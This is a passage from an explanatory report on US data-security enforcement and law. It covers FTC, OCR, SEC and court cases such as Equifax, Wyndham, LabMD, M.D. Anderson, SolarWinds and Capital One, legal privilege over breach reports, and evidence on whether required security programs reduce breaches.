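In 2019 the FTC charged Equifax with violating both the Safeguards Rule and the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million in a joint settlement with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the states. Most of the money went to a fund for consumers, and the rest to the states and the bureau as penalties. None of it was an FTC fine, because the FTC can't fine a firm for a first violation of the Safeguards Rule. The settlement also required Equifax to assess its risks and have its board certify compliance every year, and to hire an outside assessor every two years.

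The FTC has seldom charged anyone under the Safeguards Rule since then. One exception was its December 2020 complaint against Ascension Data & Analytics, a mortgage-data firm whose vendor had left the records of about 60,000 people exposed online. The agency's better-known security cases in the following years, such as those against the alcohol delivery service Drizly, the education company Chegg and the web host GoDaddy, relied on the FTC Act. Those companies aren't financial firms, so the Safeguards Rule didn't apply to them. Few examples therefore exist of how the FTC would apply the detailed list it added to the rule in 2021.

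The case against Illuminate Education, which stores student records for schools, also relied on the FTC Act. A hacker obtained the personal data of 10.1 million students, including some health information. The FTC alleged that a vendor had told Illuminate about many security flaws almost two years before the breach, and that the company hadn't adequately addressed them. It also alleged that Illuminate broke its promises to protect the data and to notify schools promptly, according to National Law Review's *When "We Take Security Seriously" Isn't Enough* (2026).

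The FTC gave the order final approval in June 2026. It bars Illuminate from misrepresenting its security practices or how quickly it reports breaches. The company must also:

- Set up a comprehensive security program.
- Delete personal information that it doesn't reasonably need, and stop collecting more.
- Publish a schedule that says why it collects each kind of information and when it will delete it.
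- Tell the FTC whenever it reports a breach of consumers' personal information to another government body.

The order therefore puts Illuminate under duties much like those the Safeguards Rule places on a lender. An order also gives the FTC a stronger threat, because the company can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of it. The FTC has written more specific requirements into its orders since 2018, when an appeals court threw out its order against the medical laboratory LabMD.

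### Judging a program after it has failed

A practical advantage of enforcement after a breach is that OCR, which can't inspect all 1.8 million organizations, can use breach reports to decide where to look. Organizations with poor security are probably overrepresented among those that report.

But some organizations with good security will report breaches too. Suppose 1,000 clinics adopted multi-factor authentication and each cut its yearly chance of a breach to 4%, as the clinic in the earlier example hoped to. About 40 of them would still have a breach in the first year, and OCR would hear only from those 40.

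Investigators also know about the breach when they judge a firm's risk assessment. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned the outcome of an event thought it had been more predictable than people who hadn't. Suppose a hospital rated 200 risks, and an attacker got in through one that it had rated "low". An investigator will naturally start with that rating, which will look careless. The investigator has much less reason to ask how many of the other 199 ratings were sensible, or whether the hospital was right to spend its money on bigger risks first.

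OCR's cases also don't show that poor risk analyses cause breaches. According to OCR, all 11 organizations in the table had inadequate analyses, but 86% of the providers, plans and clearinghouses in its random audits failed on the same duty. If the quality of the analysis didn't affect the chance of a breach, and the same failure rate still held, there would be about a 19% chance (0.86^11) that all 11 breached organizations would fail. OCR also chose cases with this failure in mind, which makes the pattern even less surprising.

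As in the Order Express case, OCR doesn't have to show that a better risk analysis would have stopped the attack. The email security company Paubox explains that the violation in these cases is the missing analysis rather than the successful attack. HIPAA requires a risk analysis from every organization it covers, so a hospital without one was already breaking the rule before the attack. The same reasoning applies to Delta Dental's missing incident response policy.

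This is a good answer if the firm has no document at all, because an investigator can establish that without hindsight. It works less well if the firm has an assessment that the regulator considers inadequate. OCR then has to decide whether the analysis was "accurate and thorough" when it already knows which risk the firm got wrong. OCR's announcements describe both situations as a failure to conduct "an accurate and thorough risk analysis", so a hospital will learn very little from them about how thorough it has to be. DFS was more specific about what Order Express had left out.

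The legal theory also doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. A firm may deserve a fine for having no risk analysis, but many other firms have none either, and most of them aren't fined because they haven't reported a breach. Unless regulators also check firms that haven't had a breach, the penalty depends partly on luck.

Hindsight matters less when a regulator can hold a firm to a standard the firm set for itself. Before the attack, Equifax had set a 48-hour limit for fixing critical flaws, so the FTC didn't need to set one afterward. Illuminate's vendor had warned it almost two years before its breach. OCR's new interest in whether organizations act on known risks could lead to more cases like these, if investigators accept a sensible repair schedule as evidence of good faith even when an attack comes before the repair.

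The delay in enforcement is harder to defend. By the time a case ends, the organization may have replaced the systems that failed, and the people who made the decisions may have left. Some organizations fix their problems while the case is open, but where they don't, patients whose data is still at risk wait for repairs that the regulator could have demanded years earlier. Other firms also wait longer to learn from the case. Assured Imaging, for example, reported its attack in May 2020, and OCR will monitor the company for two years, until 2028.

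## Court rulings on vague duties and false security claims

Firms settle almost all security cases, so judges rarely decide whether a regulator has read the law correctly. Four organizations fought their cases in court: the hotel company Wyndham, the medical laboratory LabMD, the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, and the software company SolarWinds. The first three cases reached federal appeals courts, whose rulings bind only the lower courts in the group of states each one covers. The SolarWinds case ended in a trial court.

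### The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices

The Safeguards Rule applies only to financial firms, so the FTC pursued Wyndham and LabMD under the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company deceives its customers if, for example, it claims to encrypt their data and doesn't. A practice can be unfair even without a false statement if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

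This test grew out of a political defeat for the FTC, as the Eleventh Circuit recounts in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. Congress left "unfair" undefined in 1914 so that the FTC could develop its meaning case by case. In 1978 the agency tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly on the ground that it was immoral. Congress refused to fund the FTC, which shut down for several days. In 1980 the agency narrowed its definition of unfairness, and Congress later wrote the injury test into the Act.

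The FTC began applying the Act to weak security in 2005. By 2015 it had brought more than 50 security cases under its two powers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). Wyndham's case was the first to test that authority in an appeals court, Gibson Dunn (2015) noted.

### Wyndham: how much warning a company needs

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and connected their computers to its network. Hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009. The first time, they entered through a hotel in Phoenix and guessed logins until they reached an administrator's account at Wyndham. The FTC alleged that they took payment card information from more than 619,000 people in all, and that the thefts led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

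The agency also alleged that hotels stored card numbers in readable text, and that at least one hotel's system accepted "micros", the name of the software's developer, as both user name and password. Wyndham did not learn of the second attack for about two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges. The hackers had reused malware from the first attack.

Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies which security practices the law required. The second argument relied on the constitutional rule that the government cannot punish people under a law that gives them no fair notice of what it prohibits. The Third Circuit rejected both arguments in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

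Wyndham wanted "ascertainable certainty" about its duties, a strict standard that courts use when they defer to an agency's reading of the law. The standard is strict because agencies can consider policy and politics, which makes their readings harder to predict than a judge's. But Wyndham had also insisted, seven times by the court's count, that the FTC had issued no interpretation that deserved deference. The judges said they would therefore interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. An economic law fails that less demanding test only if it is so vague that it sets no standard at all.

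The court found the injury test clear enough. It requires a company to weigh the probability and size of the harm to consumers against the cost of stronger security. The clinic in the earlier example made a similar calculation when it considered multi-factor authentication, except that the FTC's test includes the customers' losses.

The Third Circuit accepted that some cases would be close, but found that Wyndham's was not. The FTC had accused the company of using no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one, and the company should have known after the second attack that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC had also published a security guide for businesses in 2007, and its 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions listed failures very similar to Wyndham's.

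The judges gave less weight to the FTC's consent orders, which contain no admission of liability and mostly set future duties. The orders were therefore of little use to a company trying to learn what the law already required. This finding is awkward for the FTC because it develops its security standards mainly through settlements.

The court allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law. Its reasoning could also help firms charged under the HIPAA rules or the Safeguards Rule, which are agency regulations. If OCR asked a court to defer to its interpretation of "accurate and thorough", a hospital could demand the stricter standard of notice that the court did not apply to Wyndham.

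### LabMD: an order too vague to enforce

LabMD tested samples for cancer. In 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager's shared folder later contained a 1,718-page file with the names, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell its services to LabMD. LabMD refused, and the next year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

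The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed it because the agency hadn't proved that LabMD's security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners reversed him in 2016 and ordered LabMD to create a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and to have outsiders assess it every two years for 20 years. LabMD was defunct by the time of the appeal.

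In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, and ruled only on the order's wording. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order for Failing to Enjoin* points out that this avoided the larger dispute over whether the FTC can act when consumers have suffered no tangible harm. The two sides' briefs had together devoted just six pages to the order's wording, according to Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018).

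A company that violates an FTC order faces civil penalties, and one that violates a court's injunction can be held in contempt. The judges held both to the same standard of precision and imagined how a court would enforce this one:

1. The FTC complains that LabMD's program lacks some safeguard, *x*, and therefore isn't reasonably designed.
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need *x*. The FTC's expert, who is equally qualified, disagrees.
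3. The order doesn't mention *x* or give the judge any way to choose between the experts, so the FTC can't prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence.
4. If the judge requires *x* anyway, that rewrites the order after the fact. The FTC can then return to ask for *y* and *z*, until the court is in effect running LabMD's security.

The court had good reason to demand more precision from an order than negligence law requires. Judges and juries choose between experts in negligence cases, and the court traced the FTC's theory to negligence law, but a negligence verdict compensates someone for past harm, while violating an order can bring punishment. The court was less convincing when it treated the whole order as indeterminate. The order also required LabMD to name someone responsible for security and to assess its risks in three listed areas, and a judge could easily tell if LabMD had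 done no risk assessment.

Those duties closely followed the FTC's 2002 Safeguards Rule. The ruling concerned orders, so it left the rule intact. But the same argument about experts could arise whenever the FTC charged a lender with inadequate safeguards. The fixed requirements the agency added in 2021 leave less room for that argument.

The court described an order it might have upheld. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs. That order would be easy to enforce but would close only one of the ways into LabMD's network.

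### How the FTC changed its orders

The Eleventh Circuit's LabMD ruling binds lower courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the FTC Act lets a company challenge an order in any circuit where it does business. A national retailer could therefore take its case to the Eleventh Circuit, so the FTC changed its orders for all companies.

Andrew Smith, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, explained changes to the agency's data security orders in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020). The orders had used fairly standard language since the early 2000s. The new ones listed more specific safeguards, matched to the failures alleged in each complaint, according to Mondaq's *FTC Summarizes a Year of Change in Its Data Security Orders*. They also made outside assessors more accountable and gave senior executives and boards a larger role. Law Street Media's *New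 FTC Data Security Orders Provide Better Guidance and Protection* names seven such orders from 2019, including those against Equifax and D-Link, which makes internet routers and cameras.

In *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved*, Meal, Visser and colleagues (2020) argued that the orders were still vague. Two of them, Doug Meal and David Cohen, had represented Wyndham, so they weren't neutral. UNC School of Law's *New and improved* also discusses whether the new orders would survive another challenge.

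The orders still contain some general language. The Illuminate order, for instance, requires a comprehensive security program as well as a published schedule for deleting data. If a court refused to enforce the security program requirement, the FTC could still check whether the company had published the schedule.

### M.D. Anderson: what counts as "a mechanism"

In 2012 a thief stole a laptop from a faculty member at M.D. Anderson. The laptop held health information on 29,021 people and had neither encryption nor a password. The same year, a trainee lost an unencrypted USB drive with data on more than 2,000 people, and in 2013 a visiting researcher misplaced another with data on nearly 3,600.

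HHS fined M.D. Anderson Cancer Center $4,348,000: $1,348,000 for failing to encrypt data and $3 million for disclosing it. The center lost two appeals within the department and then went to court. It was the first organization to challenge a HIPAA fine in a federal appeals court, according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Decision Motivates*. HHS then conceded that it couldn't defend a fine of more than $450,000. The Fifth Circuit canceled the entire penalty in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021).

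Encryption is an addressable specification, which allows some flexibility, but the court set that flexibility aside because M.D. Anderson had decided that encryption was reasonable. The rule's text therefore required the center to "implement a mechanism" to encrypt health information. M.D. Anderson's written policy required employees to encrypt confidential data on portable devices. The center had given staff a tool for doing so, trained them to use it, and set up encryption for email and some files.

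HHS argued that the three devices had no encryption at all. The judges answered that this proved only that three people had ignored the policy or that M.D. Anderson hadn't enforced it strictly enough. They reasoned that, under HHS's theory, an organization that encrypted a million USB drives but missed three would also have broken the rule. The regulation doesn't specify how well a mechanism must work or how consistently an organization must enforce it.

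The court gave three other reasons:

- **No disclosure.** An organization discloses data only if it acts to release it and someone outside receives it. A hospital that loses records to a thief hasn't done so, and HHS couldn't show that any outsider had received the data.
- **Unequal treatment.** A Cedars-Sinai employee had lost an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients in a burglary, and HHS had imposed no penalty. It gave no adequate reason for the difference.
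- **The wrong maximum.** HHS had found "reasonable cause" rather than willful neglect. For that level of fault, Congress capped penalties at $100,000 a year for violations of the same requirement. HHS had used a cap of $1.5 million.

The first of these makes it harder for OCR to treat a hacking attack as an unlawful disclosure by the hospital. The second could make a large penalty harder to defend now, because the hospital could point to the tiny payment OCR accepted from MMG Fusion. The third may help explain why OCR's settlements are small, since an organization that expects a finding of reasonable cause knows that OCR can't threaten it with millions for one violation.

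The court's reading of "mechanism" has the widest implications for written security programs. Under that reading, a duty to have a mechanism is close to a duty to have a policy and a tool, even if most employees don't use them. The judges set no minimum, so an organization that spent heavily on enforcement and one that only handed out encryption software could both comply. According to TeachPrivacy, a privacy and security blog, the court identified real flaws in HHS's approach but overreached in places.

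Other HIPAA duties are harder to satisfy with documents alone. The duty to reduce risks, for example, depends on what an organization's safeguards achieve. If a hospital knows that staff ignore its encryption policy, OCR could charge it with failing to manage that risk and avoid another dispute over the meaning of "a mechanism". The Fifth Circuit didn't consider such a charge, and a hospital might argue that the duty is too vague.

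The ruling binds lower courts only in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* nonetheless lists court decisions that affect enforcement among the reasons for the proposed overhaul. The *HIPAA Security Proposed Rule Cheat Sheet* (2025) names M.D. Anderson as the case behind the call for clearer rules. The overhaul is stalled, so the wording that M.D. Anderson relied on remains in force.

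### SolarWinds: a security statement on a website

In December 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers had put malicious code into an update of its Orion software, which gave them potential access to the systems of thousands of customers. The hackers are widely believed to have worked for Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. This was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025).

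Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case in July 2024. The table follows Tannenbaum and colleagues.

| The SEC's claim | Result | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Press releases, blog posts and podcasts** overstated the company's security | Dismissed | Mere corporate "puffery", or vague self-praise |
| **The first report of the attack** to investors was incomplete | Dismissed | The company was still investigating, and the SEC was relying on hindsight |
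| **Poor security** broke the rules on internal accounting controls | Dismissed | Those rules protect the integrity of financial transactions |
| **Procedures for reporting incidents to management** were inadequate | Dismissed | Two misclassified incidents didn't show a systemic failure |
| **The Security Statement** on the company's website misdescribed access controls and passwords | Allowed to proceed | The public could read it, and the SEC had adequately alleged that actual practice differed materially |

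In its accounting claim, the SEC tried to turn a financial law into a general security duty. If the claim had succeeded, public companies of all kinds would have had duties similar to those in the Safeguards Rule, even though no agency had written such a rule for them.

The Security Statement was more open to legal challenge because it described particular practices. A court can compare a claim about password rules with the rules employees actually had to follow, without first deciding how strong the passwords should have been. Wyndham's privacy policy similarly promised 128-bit encryption and firewalls, and the FTC brought a separate deception claim alleging that the company didn't use them. That claim wasn't part of the appeal.

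A specific claim is also easier to defend if it is true. In 2025, as SolarWinds sought to end the case before trial, the SEC conceded that the company had assigned access by employees' roles and enforced rules for complex passwords during the period in question. The SEC's remaining claims were about those two practices. The concession didn't establish that SolarWinds had followed them everywhere, but it made the fraud case look much weaker.

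The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but it never took effect. On November 20 the SEC dropped the case permanently. SolarWinds and Brown accepted no penalty, and under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), they gave up any claim to recover their legal costs. The agency said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the decision was an exercise of its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

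The agreement doesn't explain what had changed since July, as McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) observes. The SEC's concessions and the new administration's preference for plainer fraud cases may have contributed to the dismissal. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

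### Duties, promises and public claims

The Third and Eleventh Circuits' rulings on reasonable security can both stand, despite their apparent disagreement, because they addressed different questions. The Third Circuit considered whether Wyndham had enough notice and found that a cost-benefit test provided it. The Eleventh Circuit reviewed the FTC's order against LabMD and called its standard "indeterminable". Together, the rulings let the FTC pursue a company for unreasonable security, but at least in the Eleventh Circuit, the agency's order must specify what the company has to do, not simply tell it to be reasonable in future. By the end of an investigation, the agency should know the company's systems well enough to write such an order.

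The two courts differ more directly on what makes a practice unfair. The Eleventh Circuit requires the FTC to meet the injury test and also to ground its case in a well-established policy from a statute, the Constitution or the common law. The Third Circuit did not impose the second requirement, though it left open whether meeting the injury test is enough.

A firm's written policy is enforceable only to the extent that a law makes it so. M.D. Anderson's encryption policy helped its case because the regulation required an encryption mechanism, and the policy was part of one. The FTC used Equifax's patching policy against it, but Equifax settled, so no court ruled on that approach. A legislature that wants firms to keep their written commitments should therefore require them to carry out their policies as well as adopt them.

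Rulings on false public claims depend least on anyone's view of good security, but the law covers only what a firm chooses or is required to publish. A cautious company can replace "we encrypt all customer data" with "we take security seriously" and give a regulator little to check. Disclosure duties make this harder. Since December 2023 the SEC has required public companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk, and some new AI laws both require companies to publish a security framework and prohibit false statements about it.

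## Legal reasons to write weaknesses down, or not to

A written list of weaknesses helps a firm decide what to fix, but it is also evidence of what the firm knew. In early 2018, an attacker three times encrypted the records of 85,000 patients at an orthopedic practice that Providence Medical Institute, a California physicians' group, had bought. The group then assessed the practice's systems and found obsolete software, a badly configured firewall and staff who shared logins with full administrator rights. HHS's Office for Civil Rights relied on those findings when it proposed a $240,000 penalty in its *Providence Medical Institute Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024).

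A document written before the breach can hurt a firm more. The $100,000 yearly cap that helped M.D. Anderson applies only where OCR finds "reasonable cause". For uncorrected willful neglect, the cap is $1.5 million. Both caps apply to each requirement separately and rise with inflation. Suppose a hospital rates its unencrypted laptops as a serious risk and then does nothing for three calendar years. If OCR calls that willful neglect, it can fine the hospital up to $4.5 million. A second hospital with the same laptops never does a risk analysis, so it breaks two requirements, one on analyzing risks and one on reducing them. If OCR finds reasonable cause for both, the maximum fine over the same three years is $600,000.

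The second hospital is taking a risk, because willful neglect includes reckless indifference to the rules. But OCR could still put it in the lower category. It did so with the eyewear retailer Warby Parker, which still had no adequate risk analysis almost six years after a 2018 attack, according to HHS's *Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024).

People who sue after a breach can get a firm's documents through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. To prove negligence, they must show that the firm took less care than it reasonably should have. An assessment that named the weakness and recommended a repair provides much of that proof. Such lawsuits have increased dramatically since 2020, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*. The law firm suggests that the cause may be a California privacy law that allows damages of $100 to $750 per person. A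 lender that exposed the records of 40,000 Californians could therefore face claims of $4 million to $30 million.

### Privilege and work product

Two legal doctrines let a firm withhold documents in discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It extends to consultants whose help the lawyer needs, such as a forensic firm investigating how intruders got in. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The other side can overcome this protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. Neither doctrine protects the underlying facts, so a company can't withhold its server logs even though it may be able to withhold a report about them.

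*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine give little protection to the risk assessments that HIPAA, the FTC and DFS require. Before a breach, a lawsuit is only speculative, and a firm that assesses its systems to satisfy a regulation is mostly seeking technical help, even if a lawyer supervises. A court refused to let the health insurer Premera Blue Cross withhold technology audits from the two years before its 2015 breach, because the audits were a normal part of its business. But a court protected communications between lawyers for the restaurant chain Arby's and a consultant they had hired solely to help them judge whether the chain complied with the card industry's security standard.

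The rules are less predictable after a breach, so companies put a lawyer in charge of the investigation to strengthen their claim. Typically, an outside law firm signs a three-way contract with the company and a forensic firm. The lawyers receive the findings first and decide which employees may see them. Some also advise the company to pay from its legal budget instead of its technology budget.

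### Capital One's forensic report

Capital One followed most of this routine and still lost in court. In July 2019 the bank confirmed a breach that exposed data on 100 million customers. It had kept the forensic firm Mandiant under contract since 2015 so that it could respond quickly to an incident. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on July 20, and four days later all three signed an agreement for Mandiant to provide the same services under Debevoise's direction. Mandiant delivered its report to Debevoise in September. The report later went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an outside accountant.

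Customers who had sued the bank asked for the report. A magistrate judge ordered Capital One to produce it in May 2020, and Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order a month later in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In re Capital One* (2020). He applied a two-part test for work product:

1. **Was litigation a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report?** It was, and nobody disputed this.
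2. **Would Mandiant have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit?** The bank had to show that it wouldn't have, and failed. The old and new contracts described the same services. The bank had classified its original payments to Mandiant as a "business critical" expense, and the wide distribution suggested that it needed the findings for business and regulatory reasons.

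Capital One warned that the ruling would encourage companies to stop keeping a forensic firm on call, or to bring in an unfamiliar one after each serious breach. Trenga replied in a footnote that companies could use different vendors, contracts or teams for the legal investigation. The same court later protected a separate report by the accounting firm PwC, according to Akin Gump's *Protecting Privilege*.

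But running two investigations doesn't guarantee protection. The law firm Clark Hill, which was attacked in 2017, argued that its usual security vendor had handled the business side while its lawyers hired another company, Duff & Phelps, to prepare for litigation. A federal court in Washington rejected that argument in January 2021. Clark Hill had shared the Duff & Phelps report with its technology staff and the FBI, and the court concluded that the firm had really wanted security advice.

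Both rulings apply the doctrine sensibly, since a company shouldn't be able to hide a report it would have bought anyway. But they also give companies a reason to keep such reports from the employees who have to fix the weaknesses.

### Reports that nobody writes

To study how breach lawyers respond to this uncertainty, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. All 23 breach lawyers said they didn't always encourage a written final report, and about half normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One lawyer estimated that three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most a quarter did afterward. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases.

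Lawyers also edited the reports that did get written. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers particularly wanted to avoid written recommendations. One explained that if a report lists nine repairs and the client makes three, the other six will look bad after the next breach. Recommendations can also weaken the claim to privilege, because some courts read them as a sign that the company wanted security advice.

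Investigators thought this made their clients less safe. Without a report, a company can't easily check a year later whether it finished the repairs, and its technology staff have nothing to show when they ask for money. Some advice is also impractical to give by phone. One investigator mentioned a list of 7,000 network addresses to block. Insurers complained that the secondhand summaries they got from lawyers were too vague or inaccurate to improve their estimates of risk.

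The effect on assessments done before a breach looks smaller. Some lawyers toned these documents down, and one told a security firm to leave a terrible assessment in draft. But most interviewees thought the benefit of finding weaknesses early far outweighed the legal danger. Firms subject to HIPAA or Part 500 also have less room for such tactics, because the law requires them to have an adequate assessment.

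Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. They also didn't measure whether companies without reports later suffered more breaches. Investigators may be biased because they earn money from reports, though some lawyers shared their concerns.

The study proposes a new privilege for responses to breaches. A breach would trigger the privilege whether or not the company hired a lawyer, and it would cover internal messages among technical staff. A company could share its report with insurers, auditors or regulators without losing the privilege. In exchange, companies would have to disclose standardized facts about serious breaches, or preserve evidence such as server logs and disk images for the people suing them.

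The new privilege would not cover anything written before the breach. Earlier proposals by the law professor Jeff Kosseff and by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, would have protected that material too. Schwarcz and colleagues object that this would deprive regulators and plaintiffs of evidence about whether a firm took reasonable precautions, and they found little evidence of the problem it was meant to solve. Excluding pre-breach material from the privilege suits laws that require a written risk assessment, because the regulator has to be able to read it.

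### The defense of privilege

A company has to tell its lawyers the truth to find out whom it must notify and what it may owe, and it will be less open if its opponents can read the conversation. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* adds that plaintiffs and regulators take candid remarks out of context. Early theories about a breach are also often wrong. In one case from the interviews, a chief executive learned that intruders had compromised the technology director's computer and immediately concluded that they had got in through it. Timestamps showed that the attack had begun before that computer was compromised.

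Lawyers also complained about the reports themselves. One cited a preliminary report's accusation that the company had "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", which is more a judgment than a technical finding. Others said that security firms pad their recommendations with boilerplate to sell more services.

These are good reasons to protect a lawyer's advice and an investigator's first guesses, but weaker reasons to have no final report, since by then the investigator has had time to discard the wrong theories. Lawyers avoid written reports less because of privilege itself than because they can't predict whether a court will apply it. Courts have narrowed the protection, but several rulings still uphold it, according to The Legal 500's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity*. A clearer rule in either direction would remove some of the guesswork, but only a protective one would make it safer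 to write things down.

### Rewards for documented programs

Some laws instead give firms a reason to keep records. In the U.S., *Public Law 116-321* (2021) requires HHS to consider an organization's "recognized security practices" when it enforces HIPAA. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives companies a defense against some lawsuits.

| | Federal law on HIPAA enforcement | Ohio's defense |
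|---|---|---|
| **What the firm needs** | Proof that it had recognized practices in place for at least the previous 12 months | A written security program that reasonably conforms to a named standard |
| **Which standards count** | NIST's cybersecurity framework, practices HHS developed with industry, or other programs recognized in regulations | NIST, ISO 27000 or other listed frameworks; for firms already subject to them, the HIPAA or Gramm-Leach-Bliley security rules |
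| **What it can gain** | A smaller fine, an early end to an audit, or lighter settlement terms | A complete defense to negligence and other tort claims that poor security caused a breach |
| **What it doesn't get** | Immunity, or any guaranteed discount | Protection from regulators or from claims for breach of contract |

Both are voluntary. HHS may not increase a fine because an organization lacks recognized practices, and Ohio's law doesn't set a minimum standard that plaintiffs can enforce.

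OCR was asking organizations about their security practices by August 2021, according to Holland & Knight's *Get Ready for HIPAA Questions on Your Recognized Security Practices* (2021). Providence submitted evidence of its practices that October, and OCR cut its proposed penalty by 20%, from $300,000 to $240,000. Warby Parker also submitted evidence, but OCR found it inadequate and gave no reduction. A 20% cut would have saved the company $300,000 of its $1.5 million penalty, which is now final, according to HHS's *Notice of Final Determination*.

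So organizations do ask for the credit, but it's unclear whether it changes their security. The statute doesn't specify what the 12 months must precede, and OCR credited Providence for practices it demonstrated more than three years after the attacks. This may encourage an organization under investigation to improve, but it does less to reward one that was careful beforehand. A saving of $60,000 is also small compared with the cost of running a security program for 275 providers.

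Ohio's law offers companies more protection, at least in principle, because the defense can defeat a claim entirely. But the company has to prove that its program met the standard, so it must show the court documents that a cautious lawyer might have wanted to withhold. A hospital that relied on the HIPAA rule would have to defend its risk analysis in front of the people suing it.

Evidence that companies use the Ohio defense is hard to find. They need it only if they are sued after a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that most incidents never lead to a suit and that few suits reach discovery. Counting court rulings therefore wouldn't show how many companies adopted a standard because of the law. Comparing Ohio companies with similar ones in other states might, though Utah and Iowa have since passed similar laws.

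### Ways to protect candor

A law can let firms report weaknesses in confidence. New York's acknowledgments of noncompliance go to DFS, for example, and some AI laws let developers redact the security frameworks they publish. Confidentiality keeps the details from attackers and competitors. But the regulator can still punish the firm, and a plaintiff can request the firm's copy unless the law also limits discovery.

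Limits on what plaintiffs can use in court address that second problem. Federal evidence rules already stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that firms aren't afraid to make them, and Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a similar rule for breaches. Aviation has a stronger rule, under which plaintiffs suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports but can use its investigators' factual findings. The same distinction would suit forensic reports, because it would protect the analysis while letting victims use the facts. It would suit required risk assessments poorly, because the dispute is often about the firm's analysis itself.

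For those assessments, credit for faults that a firm finds and fixes itself looks more promising. HIPAA already has a version of this. OCR can't fine an organization for a violation it corrects within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about it, unless the cause was willful neglect. Thirty days is enough to turn on multi-factor authentication but probably not to replace an old ultrasound machine. OCR can extend the period. If it routinely did so for organizations that wrote down a repair schedule and kept to it, a hospital that listed its unencrypted laptops would be at less of a disadvantage compared with one that never looked for them.

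## Evidence on whether required programs reduce breaches

A required security program reduces breaches only if the rule gets firms to write the documents, the documents lead them to spend money, the money pays for safeguards that staff use, and those safeguards stop attacks. The evidence is strong that the rules produce documents and fairly good that close supervision raises spending, but mostly indirect on whether the rules change safeguards. The few studies of the effect on breaches have conflicting results, and all have serious weaknesses.

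### Why breaches are hard to count

Researchers can count only the breaches that someone discovers and reports. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that only one breach in ten is discovered.

Better security can increase the number of breaches a firm reports, even when fewer occur. Suppose a hospital has ten break-ins a year and notices one of them. It then tightens its logins and installs monitoring software, which cuts the break-ins to six and lets it notice half of them. The hospital now reports three breaches a year instead of one.

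The number of hospitals counted as having a breach also depends on how researchers treat hospital chains. Angst and colleagues found 515 US hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found 234 using the same databases. The numbers probably differ because Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in a chain when the chain had a breach, since most hospitals share a patient index with the rest of their chain.

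Regulated firms also differ from unregulated ones in ways that affect their risk. Chang, Jayachandran and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board found that cyberattacks are more likely to target larger establishments and those of publicly traded companies. A large bank may therefore have more breaches than a furniture shop, whatever rules it follows. Researchers have almost no unregulated hospitals to compare with regulated ones, because HIPAA covers nearly all hospitals.

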